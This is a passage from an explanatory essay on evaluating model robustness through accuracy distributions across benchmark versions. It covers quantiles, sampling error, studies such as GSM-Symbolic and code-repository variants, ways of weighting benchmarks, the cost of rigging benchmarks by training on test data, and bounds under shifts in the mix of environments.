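A third experiment shows that one rule can have better accuracy quantiles than another across known environments and still do worse in a new one. The task in ColoredMNIST is to classify a handwritten digit as low (0–4) or high (5–9). The digits are red or green, and a rule based on colour alone is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. A rule based on shape is right 75% of the time in both, so the colour rule has the better mean, worst case and quantiles. In the test environment, the colour rule is right only 10% of the time, while the shape rule stays at 75%.

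Ordinary training scored 27.9% in that test environment. EQRM scored 71.4% when it started from a model with some ordinary training, and 53.4% from scratch. It could rely on shape rather than colour because at high values of α its smoothed curve penalises any spread between environments. An organiser who only calculated quantiles from the two training environments would have chosen colour.

### One example, several summaries

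Here are the accuracies of two imaginary models on ten versions of a benchmark, in percent.

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 | 89 | 91 | 90 | 88 | 90 | 91 | 60 | 91 |
| Model B | 85 | 84 | 86 | 85 | 83 | 86 | 85 | 84 | 82 | 85 |

Which model is more robust depends on how we summarise the scores.

| Summary | A | B | What it rewards |
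|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.0 | 84.5 | High accuracy overall, even with an occasional collapse |
| Standard deviation | 9.5 | 1.3 | Evenness, however low the scores |
| 90% quantile accuracy | 88 | 83 | Good scores on nine versions out of ten, whatever happens on the tenth |
| Average of the two lowest | 74 | 82.5 | Avoiding both frequent and severe failures |
| Worst case | 60 | 82 | Avoiding a collapse on any version tested |

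With ten versions, the 90% quantile accuracy is the second-lowest score, so A's would still be 88 even if it had scored zero on version 9. Averaging the lowest scores takes the worst one into account. Statisticians call the general form of this average a superquantile.

A's quantile accuracy is also much less certain than it looks. One collapse in ten versions is compatible with a long-run collapse rate of about 2% to 40%, by the Wilson interval described earlier. A's 90% quantile accuracy is close to 88% if the true rate is 5%, but about 60% if it is 15%. A small change in how often A collapses could move the quantile accuracy by almost 30 points while changing the mean by only about three.

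Using the full cumulative curve removes the need to choose a single share in advance. Read from the top, the curve shows how often each model reaches a required accuracy.

| Required accuracy | Versions on which A reaches it | Versions on which B reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 83% | 90% | 90% |
| 85% | 90% | 60% |
| 88% | 90% | 0% |
| 90% | 70% | 0% |

The curves cross at 83%. Someone who needs 80% accuracy every time should choose B, and someone who needs 88% most of the time should choose A. If one model had the better curve at every threshold, it would also have the better mean, worst case and quantiles, so nobody would need to choose between these summaries.

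### Subtracting sampling error

Before calling a spread fragility, organisers should subtract the part that sampling error explains, as described earlier.

Suppose each version has 1,000 items. B's scores have a variance of 1.6 squared points, and sampling error alone would produce 1.3. That leaves 0.3, so B's true accuracy varies by perhaps half a point. A's scores have a variance of 90.9, and sampling error accounts for 1.1 of it.

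To check whether a remainder could be due to chance, we can add up the squared differences from the mean accuracy and divide the sum by the sampling variance. If the true accuracy is the same for every version, the result for ten versions averages 9 and exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time.

- For B it is 14.5/1.31, or about 11, so there is no good evidence that B's accuracy varies at all.
- For A it is over 700.
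- For A without version 9 it is about 9, where chance alone would give 8.

On nine versions, A is therefore as steady as B, but it fails badly on version 9. Its standard deviation of 9.5 points misleadingly suggests that it is erratic in general. The organisers should find out what was different about version 9 and collect more versions like it.

Sampling error also lowers the worst case, as it did in the earlier search for weak topics. If a model's true accuracy is 85% on every version, the lowest of ten scores would average about 83.3%, and the lowest of a hundred about 82.2%. Worst cases are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same number of versions of the same size.

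### Fifty versions of one mathematics test

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known study of accuracy distributions. It introduced the templates mentioned earlier, which vary the names and numbers in 100 GSM8k questions. Annotators specified the allowed values and conditions, for instance that a division must give a whole number. A program then filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 versions of the 100-question test.

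Mirzadeh and colleagues ran 25 language models on all 50 versions. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst versions was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, accuracy on the original questions was above the centre of the distribution. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into training data, and that models match patterns instead of reasoning formally.

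The last column below, which is not from the study, applies the earlier standard-error formula to 100 independent questions.

| Model | Original 100 questions | Mean of 50 versions | Standard deviation | Expected from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 87% | 79.1% | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 1.9 | 2.2 |
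| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Every model in the study varied less than this formula predicts. The wide ranges are also expected, because the highest and lowest of 50 draws from a normal distribution are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart. This gives a range of 13 points for Gemma2-9B and 15 for Phi-3.5-mini.

The formula is not quite the right comparison, however, because all 50 versions use the same templates. A model that solved each template either every time or never would get the same score on every version. Mirzadeh and colleagues make this point when they say that a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary so much. The standard deviation therefore measures how inconsistent a model is within templates. For Gemma2-9B, a standard deviation of 3 points implies that, given two random variants of the same question, the model gets one right and the other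 wrong about 18% of the time. This inconsistency is a weakness, but it does not mean that some versions were harder for the model than others.

### Was the original score unusually high?

Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the original score with the new ones using a one-sample t-test, which treats the original score as exact. By this test, the 7.9-point gap for Gemma2-9B is almost 19 standard errors. But the original score comes from only 100 questions, so it has sampling error too. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected to the test for this reason and preferred a two-sample test. With a two-sample test, the gap is about 2.3 standard errors.

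Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under those assumptions. This concedes slightly too much, because 2.3 standard errors is significant at the usual 5% level for a single model. But it is weak evidence when a study tests 25 models.

The count of 21 out of 25 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models answered the same original questions. If those happened to be slightly easy, most models' accuracies would shift in the same direction. Five base models have exactly the same means and standard deviations on the 50 versions as their instruction-tuned counterparts. Separate runs would almost never match so exactly, so some of these entries are probably copies.

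Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the open-weight models again with a method that uses the shared templates. For each model, they fitted

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + βV + uᵢ,

where p is the chance of a correct answer, V is 1 for a new variant and 0 for an original question, and uᵢ is the difficulty of template i. A negative β means that the model does worse on variants than on originals of the same difficulty. To find how uncertain β was, they resampled whole templates 2,000 times.

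Eight of the 20 models changed significantly, before correction for multiple tests. Chance alone would produce about one, so the effect is probably real for some models but not universal. With 100 templates, the test could also miss a modest drop in the other 12.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new variants contained larger numbers than the original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close but widened them slightly to get enough valid variants. Half of the remaining cases were no longer significant after taking number size into account. The original questions and the variants thus came from slightly different populations, much like ImageNet and its replication.

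The evidence for fragility is stronger where the questions changed more. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added two clauses to each question, the mean accuracy of the instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B fell from 79.1% to 41.8%. In a separate test, they added a detail that should not affect the answer. For example, one question asks how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days and mentions that five were a bit small, and some models subtracted the five. This change lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 63.1% and o1-preview's to 77.4%. These drops are far larger than sampling error and are visible from the means alone, without the spread.

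All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o's accuracy already barely fell when only names and numbers changed. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post about whether 2026 frontier models still fail in these ways, reports finding no earlier follow-up that showed the problems had gone away.

### Random variants of code repositories

More recent evidence comes from software agents, language models that read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 54 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro and rewrote the surrounding code without changing what it does. They tested four models, each in two harnesses, which they call scaffolds.

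To make one variant, a program:

1. picks three of 14 rewriting rules, such as swapping the branches of an if-statement, renaming local variables or inserting code that never runs;
2. picks random files for each rule, always including the files that the agent must repair;
3. applies each rule at 70% of the places in those files where it fits.

Mahmud and colleagues checked every rule on three projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and no test result changed. They also did not change the test files, so the standard for a correct repair stayed the same. The program does not use an agent's results when it makes a variant, so each variant is a random draw from Q and not the product of a search for failures.

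For each task, they ran the agent 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 variants. As with versions and items earlier, spreading a fixed number of runs over as many variants as possible gives the most precise estimate of the *average* success rate. But one run per variant can't measure the *spread* of success rates across variants, because a failure can come from the variant or from the agent's randomness. An agent that succeeds half the time on every variant would get about ten successes in 20, and so would an agent that always succeeds on half of the variants and never on the rest. Organisers who want quantiles need at least two runs per variant, and preferably many more.

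The average success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the fall was statistically significant in six. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in the simpler scaffold on SWE-bench Pro. Success rates on three of the 26 tasks fell by nearly 40 points each, which accounted for about two-thirds of that drop, so the average describes hardly any of the individual tasks.

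The models' ranking by accuracy lost changed between scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in one scaffold and 5.5 in the other, while MiniMax M2.5 lost 2.7 and 0.5. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and task. That is plausible, but ten of the 16 drops are indistinguishable from zero, so some of the change in ranking is probably noise. The confidence intervals also account only for variation between repeated runs on these 54 tasks, not for the choice of tasks.

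Success rates don't capture the full effect of rewriting the code. Even among successful runs, agents cost 4% to 23% more on the rewritten code in all eight combinations on SWE-bench Verified. When a variant contained too many decoys, agents often noticed them and restored the original code, so Mahmud and colleagues limited how many files the decoys could affect.

### Twenty seeds from one generator

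Random versions of a benchmark don't always reveal much variation in accuracy. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses generated conversations to test whether a language model withdraws a conclusion when new evidence contradicts it. A program builds each conversation and works out the correct answer from a graph of rules about invented things with names like "Kitylu". A new random seed gives a new set of conversations.

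They ran eight models on 20 seeded versions. For five of the models, the standard deviation of accuracy was below 4% of the mean, which is under 3.2 points for a model that scores 80%. Each version had 30 conversations of each type, which gave roughly 380 answers for the type with more questions. At 80% accuracy, sampling error alone would give a standard deviation of about 2 points, so it can account for most of the spread.

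Sadhu and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.949. This is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models and conditions rather than from the choice of seed. Like the correlations between rankings discussed earlier, it is higher when the models differ widely in accuracy. If their true accuracies had a standard deviation of 15 points, a correlation of 0.949 would still leave a standard deviation of about 3.5 points between seeds.

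A narrow distribution shows only that a model is stable under the changes in Q. All 20 versions used the easy settings of one generator. With harder settings, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on one type of question fell from 50.8% to 31.4%.

Changing the order of two questions also affected the results. Sadhu and colleagues measured how much better each model handled evidence for its current belief than evidence against it. For one Gemma 4 model, this gap was about −1 point in the usual order and 26 points in the reverse order. Running twenty more seeds would not have revealed this, because every seed used the same order.

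### Answers that flip while accuracy stays level

A model can have the same accuracy on two versions of a benchmark even though it answers many items differently. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the possible outcomes for an image before and after a change, such as added fog, into five groups. Here are invented counts for 1,000 bird photographs.

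| Before the change | After the change | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 850 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 50 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 30 |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 20 |

Accuracy is 90% both times because the 50 new mistakes and 50 corrections in the second and third rows cancel out. Yet the classifier changed its answer on 120 photographs. If the new mistakes were all juvenile gulls and the corrections were all mallards, an agency counting gulls would be much worse off.

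The two accuracies alone don't determine how many right answers became wrong. If the classifier gets 900 of 1,000 photographs right each time, that number could be anywhere from 0 to 100, because it could have gotten between 800 and 900 of the same photographs right both times. A standard deviation of zero over many versions would not narrow this range.

Confidence can change without any flip. Suppose the agency accepts a classifier's answer only when its confidence is at least 80% and sends the rest to a person. If fog lowers the confidence on a correctly named bird from 90% to 60%, accuracy stays the same, but a person now has to check the image. Wei and colleagues prove that organisers who keep the separate predictions for both conditions need only one more count per class, the number of images classified correctly both times, to bound the number of such cases as tightly as all five counts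 would. They need the matched results for each image to find the exact number.

Matched results also help organisers choose what to test next. Wei and colleagues studied 44 image classifiers on photographs that were displayed on a screen or printed and then photographed again, which is slow. They first applied artificial corruptions to the originals and ranked the correctly classified images by the average probability each classifier still gave to the right answer. Under mild conditions, the 20% of images with the lowest averages contained 67% of the failures on screen and 45% in print. Ranking by the classifier's confidence on the unaltered image found 58% and 36%.

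Evaluators can count flips only when versions contain altered copies of the same items, as GSM-Symbolic and the code variants do. The bird benchmark never repeats a photograph across quarters, so evaluators can't break down its accuracy distribution this way. If its organisers add the corrupted copies suggested earlier, they could publish the classifier's answer to each one alongside the quarterly accuracies.

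## Choosing the set of benchmarks behind the distribution

An accuracy distribution measures robustness only to the changes its versions contain, so organisers can greatly alter the result by choosing different versions. Classifier B from the first section scored 95% or 96% in six quarters and about 84% in the two late summers, and its 90% quantile accuracy is 83%. Suppose the organisers add 22 versions, each a new random draw from the same spring's uploads, and B scores 95% or 96% on all of them. The late summers now make up 7% of the 30 versions. B's 90% quantile accuracy rises to 95% and its standard deviation falls from 5.6 points to about 3, although B is no better at classifying late-summer photographs.

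Adding unrelated tasks has the opposite effect. A language model might score 95% on arithmetic, 70% on law and 50% on translating Welsh, and keep those scores under any change in wording or date. The large spread between its scores would reflect how its skill varies between tasks, not its robustness.

To measure robustness, organisers should keep the question and the rules for a correct answer the same in every version, and vary the inputs in ways the user expects. Before they see any scores, they should also decide how common each condition will be. If half of a conservation agency's photographs arrive between July and September, versions from those months should make up half of the set or carry half of the weight.

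### How the choice of tasks changes the winner

Leaderboards that average many tasks also depend on which tasks they include. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) recalculated the rankings on four popular collections of tasks after leaving some tasks out.

There are 70 ways to choose four of SuperGLUE's eight language tasks. Dehghani and colleagues ranked about 55 models by their average score on each choice. Six models came first on at least one choice, and there were almost 60 different orderings of the top three. They also examined five tasks from Long Range Arena, which compares 11 models on long inputs. The model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five, and leaving out one task could put either of two other models first overall.

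The third collection, VTAB, tests image models on 19 tasks, including some that use medical images or simulated scenes. Across 32 models, the ranking on a single task had an average Kendall's τ of about 0.60 with the overall ranking, which means the two rankings ordered about a fifth of model pairs differently. On some tasks the correlation was negative. Two of the tasks use the same images, one for counting objects and one for judging distance, which gives those images extra weight in the average.

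On the fourth collection, which includes 46 Atari games, the models ranked differently by average than by median. Programs score far above people on a few of the games, and those scores dominate the average.

Some of this reshuffling is probably noise. Many of the SuperGLUE models were variants of one design, so their scores were probably close, and small sampling errors could have changed the winner. The models are also long out of date. But the lower correlations on VTAB are harder to dismiss, because the models tested on it differed more in design, size and training data.

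A collection can also favour one kind of model even if it has no duplicate tasks. Dehghani and colleagues point out that seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, require a model to compare two or more pieces of text. This favours models that process the texts together, even though doing so is often too slow for large-scale use.

### Uneven performance inside a benchmark

An average can hide similar differences within a single benchmark. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose a measure called Harmony, which describes how evenly a model's performance spreads over a benchmark's subdomains, such as microbes, plants and animals in a biology test.

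Let wᵢ be the share of items in subdomain i, aᵢ the model's accuracy there, and μ its accuracy on the whole benchmark. Each subdomain gets a score for how close its accuracy is to the overall figure:

Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²).

Multiplying by the subdomain's size and rescaling gives shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼKⱼ.

With k subdomains, Harmony is the entropy of these shares divided by its largest possible value:

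H = −(1/ln k) Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Harmony is 1 if all subdomains have the same size and accuracy, and close to 0 if one subdomain holds nearly all of the share. The bandwidth b is about 1.5 times the median distance between the subdomain accuracies and their median, but never less than two percentage points. The following results are invented and cover four subdomains of the bird benchmark.

| Share of photographs | Accuracy in each subdomain | Harmony |
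|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 1.00 |
| 25% each | 84%, 88%, 92%, 96% | 0.93 |
| 25% each | 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% | 0.93 |
| 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.42 |

The second and third rows have the same Harmony because b grows with the spread of the accuracies, but an agency would care a great deal whether the worst subdomain is at 84% or 60%. In the last row, every subdomain has the same 90% accuracy, yet Harmony is low because one subdomain is much larger than the others. Harmony is therefore useful as a warning to look at the separate accuracies, but it cannot replace them.

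Most benchmarks have no official subdomains, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues identify them automatically by grouping items for which a model assigns similar probabilities to the possible answers. The subdomains can therefore differ between models. Using fixed groups based on the text of the questions gave similar results.

They calculated Harmony for 36 models from five open families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Harmony varied widely between benchmarks, and it tended to differ more between models on benchmarks where its average was low (correlation −0.79). Larger models did not consistently perform more evenly. Harmony rose with size in the Gemma and OLMo families but fell in the Qwen and Llama families. During the training of two OLMo models, Harmony dipped and then rose steadily while overall accuracy changed only slightly, so most of that change would not have been visible from accuracy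 alone.

Next, the team removed items that were very similar to others. Accuracy stayed about the same on BoolQ, a reading test with high Harmony, but often shifted significantly on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with low Harmony. The comparison is not quite fair, because the team's formula removes more items when Harmony is lower. It removes about 7% of a benchmark with a Harmony of 0.9 and 24% of one with a Harmony of 0.5, so we would expect scores on the second benchmark to move more anyway.

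Uzunoğlu and colleagues say that Harmony does not measure robustness to a shift outside the benchmark. A bird benchmark could spread its photographs evenly over ducks, finches, gulls and owls, and have high Harmony for every classifier, yet contain no pictures from a camera trap.

### Giving less weight to near-copies

If a leaderboard lists the same mathematics test five times, equal weighting counts the same results five times. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, keep all the entries but reduce the weight of similar ones:

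1. An embedding model turns the written description of each benchmark into a list of numbers, which gives a distance d between any two benchmarks.
2. A formula converts each distance into a similarity, exp(−d²/2h²), which is 1 for identical descriptions and near 0 for unrelated ones. The constant h sets how close two descriptions must be to count as similar.
3. The density of a benchmark is the sum of its similarities to every benchmark in the collection, including itself.
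4. Its weight is 1 divided by its density.

Five identical entries with no other close neighbours each have a density of 5 and a weight of 1/5, so together they count as one benchmark. Lin and Lin use these weights when they place the models on a common ability scale, much as in the equating methods described earlier.

They tested the method on 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. When they listed one benchmark four more times, models moved an average of 1.95 places under equal weighting but only 0.63 under the new weights. Rewording the copies' descriptions raised the average under the new weights to 0.96. Some models still moved as many as 44 places with exact copies.

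The method did worse than equal weighting when few models had results on the copies. With only a quarter of the results copied, models moved an average of 0.76 places under the new weights and 0.68 under equal weighting. This happened because the original benchmark got only a fifth of its intended weight even for models with no scores on its four copies. Lin and Lin fixed this by calculating density separately for each model, using only the benchmarks on which it has a score. Average movement then fell to 0.15 places.

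Better balance did not clearly improve their predictions of how models would rank on benchmarks left out of the calculation. In their stricter test, the correlation between the predicted and actual orders averaged 0.839 with the new weights and 0.840 with equal ones. Using all of the benchmarks gave a higher correlation than using a selected ten, which gave 0.804, but the improvement was smaller and not significant after they removed benchmarks that developers had run inconsistently.

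The same kind of weights could correct B's accuracy distribution. The 22 extra spring versions and the one they copy would share a weight of one, and B's 90% quantile accuracy would return to 83%. But the organisers could not base these weights on written descriptions, because every version of the bird benchmark has nearly the same description, so the method would treat late summer as another copy of spring. They would need to calculate the distances between versions from the conditions that differ, such as the date, the region and the share of young birds.

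Reducing the weight of similar versions also assumes that the similarity is an accident of how organisers built the collection. If an agency takes 80% of its photographs in spring, spring versions should have 80% of the weight, however alike they are.

### How many datasets a developer must train on

The method of combining results also affects how easily a developer can reach first place by training on the test data. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat this as a problem in voting theory. The datasets are voters, the models are candidates, and training a model on a dataset is like bribing a voter to rank one candidate higher. For each model, they calculate the smallest number of datasets its developer would have to train on for it to rank first.

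When models are ranked by average accuracy, the developer should start with the datasets that leave the most room for improvement. Suppose a model trails the leader by an average of five points over 20 datasets, or 100 points in total. If it scores 45% and 50% on its two weakest datasets, raising both to 100% adds 105 points, which is enough to win.

Gordienko and colleagues compared average accuracy with three other rules. Under median accuracy, the model with the highest middle score wins. Under pairwise majority, a model wins if it does at least as well as each rival on at least half the datasets. Mean win rate is the share of models that a model equals or beats on each dataset, averaged over the datasets. The table gives the number of datasets the median model would need.

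| Rule | MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 16 | 13 |
| Median accuracy | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

These figures describe a middling model, but a developer with a model near the top has more reason to cheat and needs a smaller gain to reach first place. If trained on at most five MMLU subjects, three of the 22 models (14%) could rank first under average accuracy, and one (5%) could under mean win rate. Each count includes the model that already ranks first, so two other models could reach first place this way under average accuracy and none could under mean win rate.

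The calculation assumes that training on a dataset raises the model's score on that dataset to 100% and leaves its other scores unchanged. Gordienko and colleagues chose this assumption to favour the developer, and a real leak would usually help less. Mean win rate also depends on which models are in the comparison, which is a serious drawback. The organisers of HELM switched from mean win rate to average scores in 2025 partly for this reason.

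New photographs every quarter make this kind of cheating harder. Developers can still train on photographs from earlier Augusts, but if that improves accuracy next August, the model really has become better at recognizing late-summer birds.

### The case for a few static benchmarks

Choosing and weighting benchmarks would be unnecessary if a few static test sets gave the right answer. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that model rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because rankings of image classifiers, unlike their accuracies, have carried over well between datasets.

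In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the size of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, but used none of ImageNet's classes. They chose images from a huge web collection by comparing each caption with the definition of a class, and nobody checked the labels.

They then took six network designs that had each marked an advance on ImageNet, from AlexNet in 2012 to ConvNeXt in 2022, and trained them from scratch on the new images, with the same training and tuning budget for each. The best design reached only about 50% accuracy, compared with about 85% on ImageNet, largely because the labels were noisy. Yet the six designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each later design's relative improvement over AlexNet was roughly the same as it had been there.

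Six designs can be ranked in 720 orders, so this is very unlikely to be luck. However, the designs were landmarks from a ten-year period, with large gaps between many of them. Designs of nearly equal accuracy could easily have swapped ranks.

Salaudeen and Hardt also give a good reason to prefer rankings. Random label errors lower every model's accuracy, but two benchmarks that differ only in such errors still measure the same skill and should rank the models in the same order. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what benchmark results can justify, adds that ImageNet rankings stay largely the same under different scoring rules, such as counting a model as right if the correct class is among its top five guesses.

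In the ImageNot experiment, Salaudeen and Hardt trained each design again on the new data. They therefore tested whether a good *design* for one dataset is a good design for another, but not how well a finished model performs on inputs that differ from its training data. The result can reassure a team deciding which network to train on its own bird photographs, but a team that plans to use an existing classifier on a new kind of photograph needs other evidence, such as the ImageNet replication described earlier.

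Hardt also accepts that the argument is weaker for current language models. Developers train them on different, mostly undisclosed data, so a worse model may rank higher because it had more training for the test. He suggests training every model on the same task data before comparing them. Averaging over many tasks adds another difficulty, since including a few weak models can change the order of the strongest ones.

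### Choosing a model or relying on it

A ranking does not show how much accuracy the best model loses. On the Threshold0.7 version of ImageNet that Recht and colleagues built, the 13 best models lost between 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points of top-5 accuracy, and none moved more than one place. On MatchedFrequency, models lost almost 12 points of top-1 accuracy and also kept nearly the same order, so someone who saw only the rankings could not have told the two results apart.

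Whether this matters depends on the decision. If a photography website is going to use a classifier anyway and only wants the best one available, a stable ranking is enough, because the website does not need to know whether the one it picks will be right 95% or 83% of the time. One or two well-made static sets may then be a better choice than an evolving benchmark, especially if the candidates are far apart in accuracy.

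A conservation agency that requires 90% accuracy in August needs the accuracies themselves to decide whether to rely on any classifier. If the best of five classifiers is right only 84% of the time, the agency should keep paying people to identify birds.

Even for choosing a model, a ranking is useful only if it holds in the conditions that matter. The order of A and B, for example, reverses in late summer. Organisers can check for this by running the two or three leading models on a small sample from each important condition, and build a full series of versions only if the order changes or the required accuracy is in doubt.

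### When the mix of environments changes

Even a well-chosen set of versions reflects the conditions the organisers found, and those conditions may become more or less common. In *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts*, Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia (2025) work out how much worse a model's results can get if the population of environments changes by a limited amount. They study federated learning, which trains one model across many users' devices without collecting their data. Each user is an environment with its own mix of inputs, and the users seen so far are a sample from a larger population.

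If that population stays the same, they can put limits on the whole curve of accuracies for unseen users. For K environments, one part of the allowance for chance is

√(ln(2(K + 1)/δ) / (2K)),

where δ is the risk that the guarantee fails. At δ = 5%, this is about 10 percentage points for 500 environments but 61 for eight. For the eight quarters of the bird benchmark, the allowance is so large that the guarantee rules out almost nothing about future quarters, even if we treat them as independent draws.

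Najafi and colleagues then let the population change. The simplest change keeps the same kinds of environment but alters their proportions. To find the worst case, a program reweights the known environments, shifting weight towards those with high error until the new weights differ from the old ones by the maximum allowed. An f-divergence measures this difference. One common f-divergence is the average of (α − 1)², where α is an environment's new weight divided by its old one.

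For example, suppose the agency fears that late summer could supply 50% of its photographs instead of 25%. The two late-summer quarters would then have α = 2 and the other six α = 2/3, and the divergence would be 1/3. Without the allowances for chance, the worst average accuracy under *any* new weights with a divergence of at most 1/3 is as follows.

| Classifier | Average over the eight quarters | Worst average with a divergence of 1/3 |
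|---|---|---|
| A | 91.0% | 90.6% |
| B | 92.5% | 89.5% |

B's average is no longer higher after the change, so an agency that expects a shift of this size should prefer A. The calculation needs only the accuracies the organisers already have. Najafi and colleagues also give a version for the whole curve, which bounds how often accuracy can fall below a chosen level.

A harder case is a change that brings in new kinds of environment. A Wasserstein distance measures this shift as, roughly, how much the inputs would have to change to turn one population into the other. Each user's device searches for the most damaging change to its own data within a given radius and returns the model's loss on the changed data. A central program then divides the total permitted change among the users to make the average loss as high as possible. The proof for this case covers only the average, so it gives no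 guarantee for a quantile accuracy.

In experiments with 1,000 simulated users, each with 1,000 images from datasets such as CIFAR-10, bounds calculated from 500 users held for the other 500. They also held when the team gave the target users images with different resolutions or colours. The team created all of these shifts artificially, so the experiments provide good evidence that the bounds work as the mathematics predicts but little evidence of how much real populations change.

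The main limitation is that someone has to specify the size of the shift. It cannot be estimated from results in the old environments, and if the real shift is larger, the guarantee no longer applies. Reweighting also gives no weight to anything outside the sample. The bird benchmark's eight quarters contain no camera-trap pictures, so no choice of weights can show how B would do on them. The Wasserstein bound can cover new pictures if they are close enough to the old ones, but a typical measure of closeness allows no change in the correct answers. With that measure, the bound would not cover a year in which ornithologists split a species and the agency adopted the new names.
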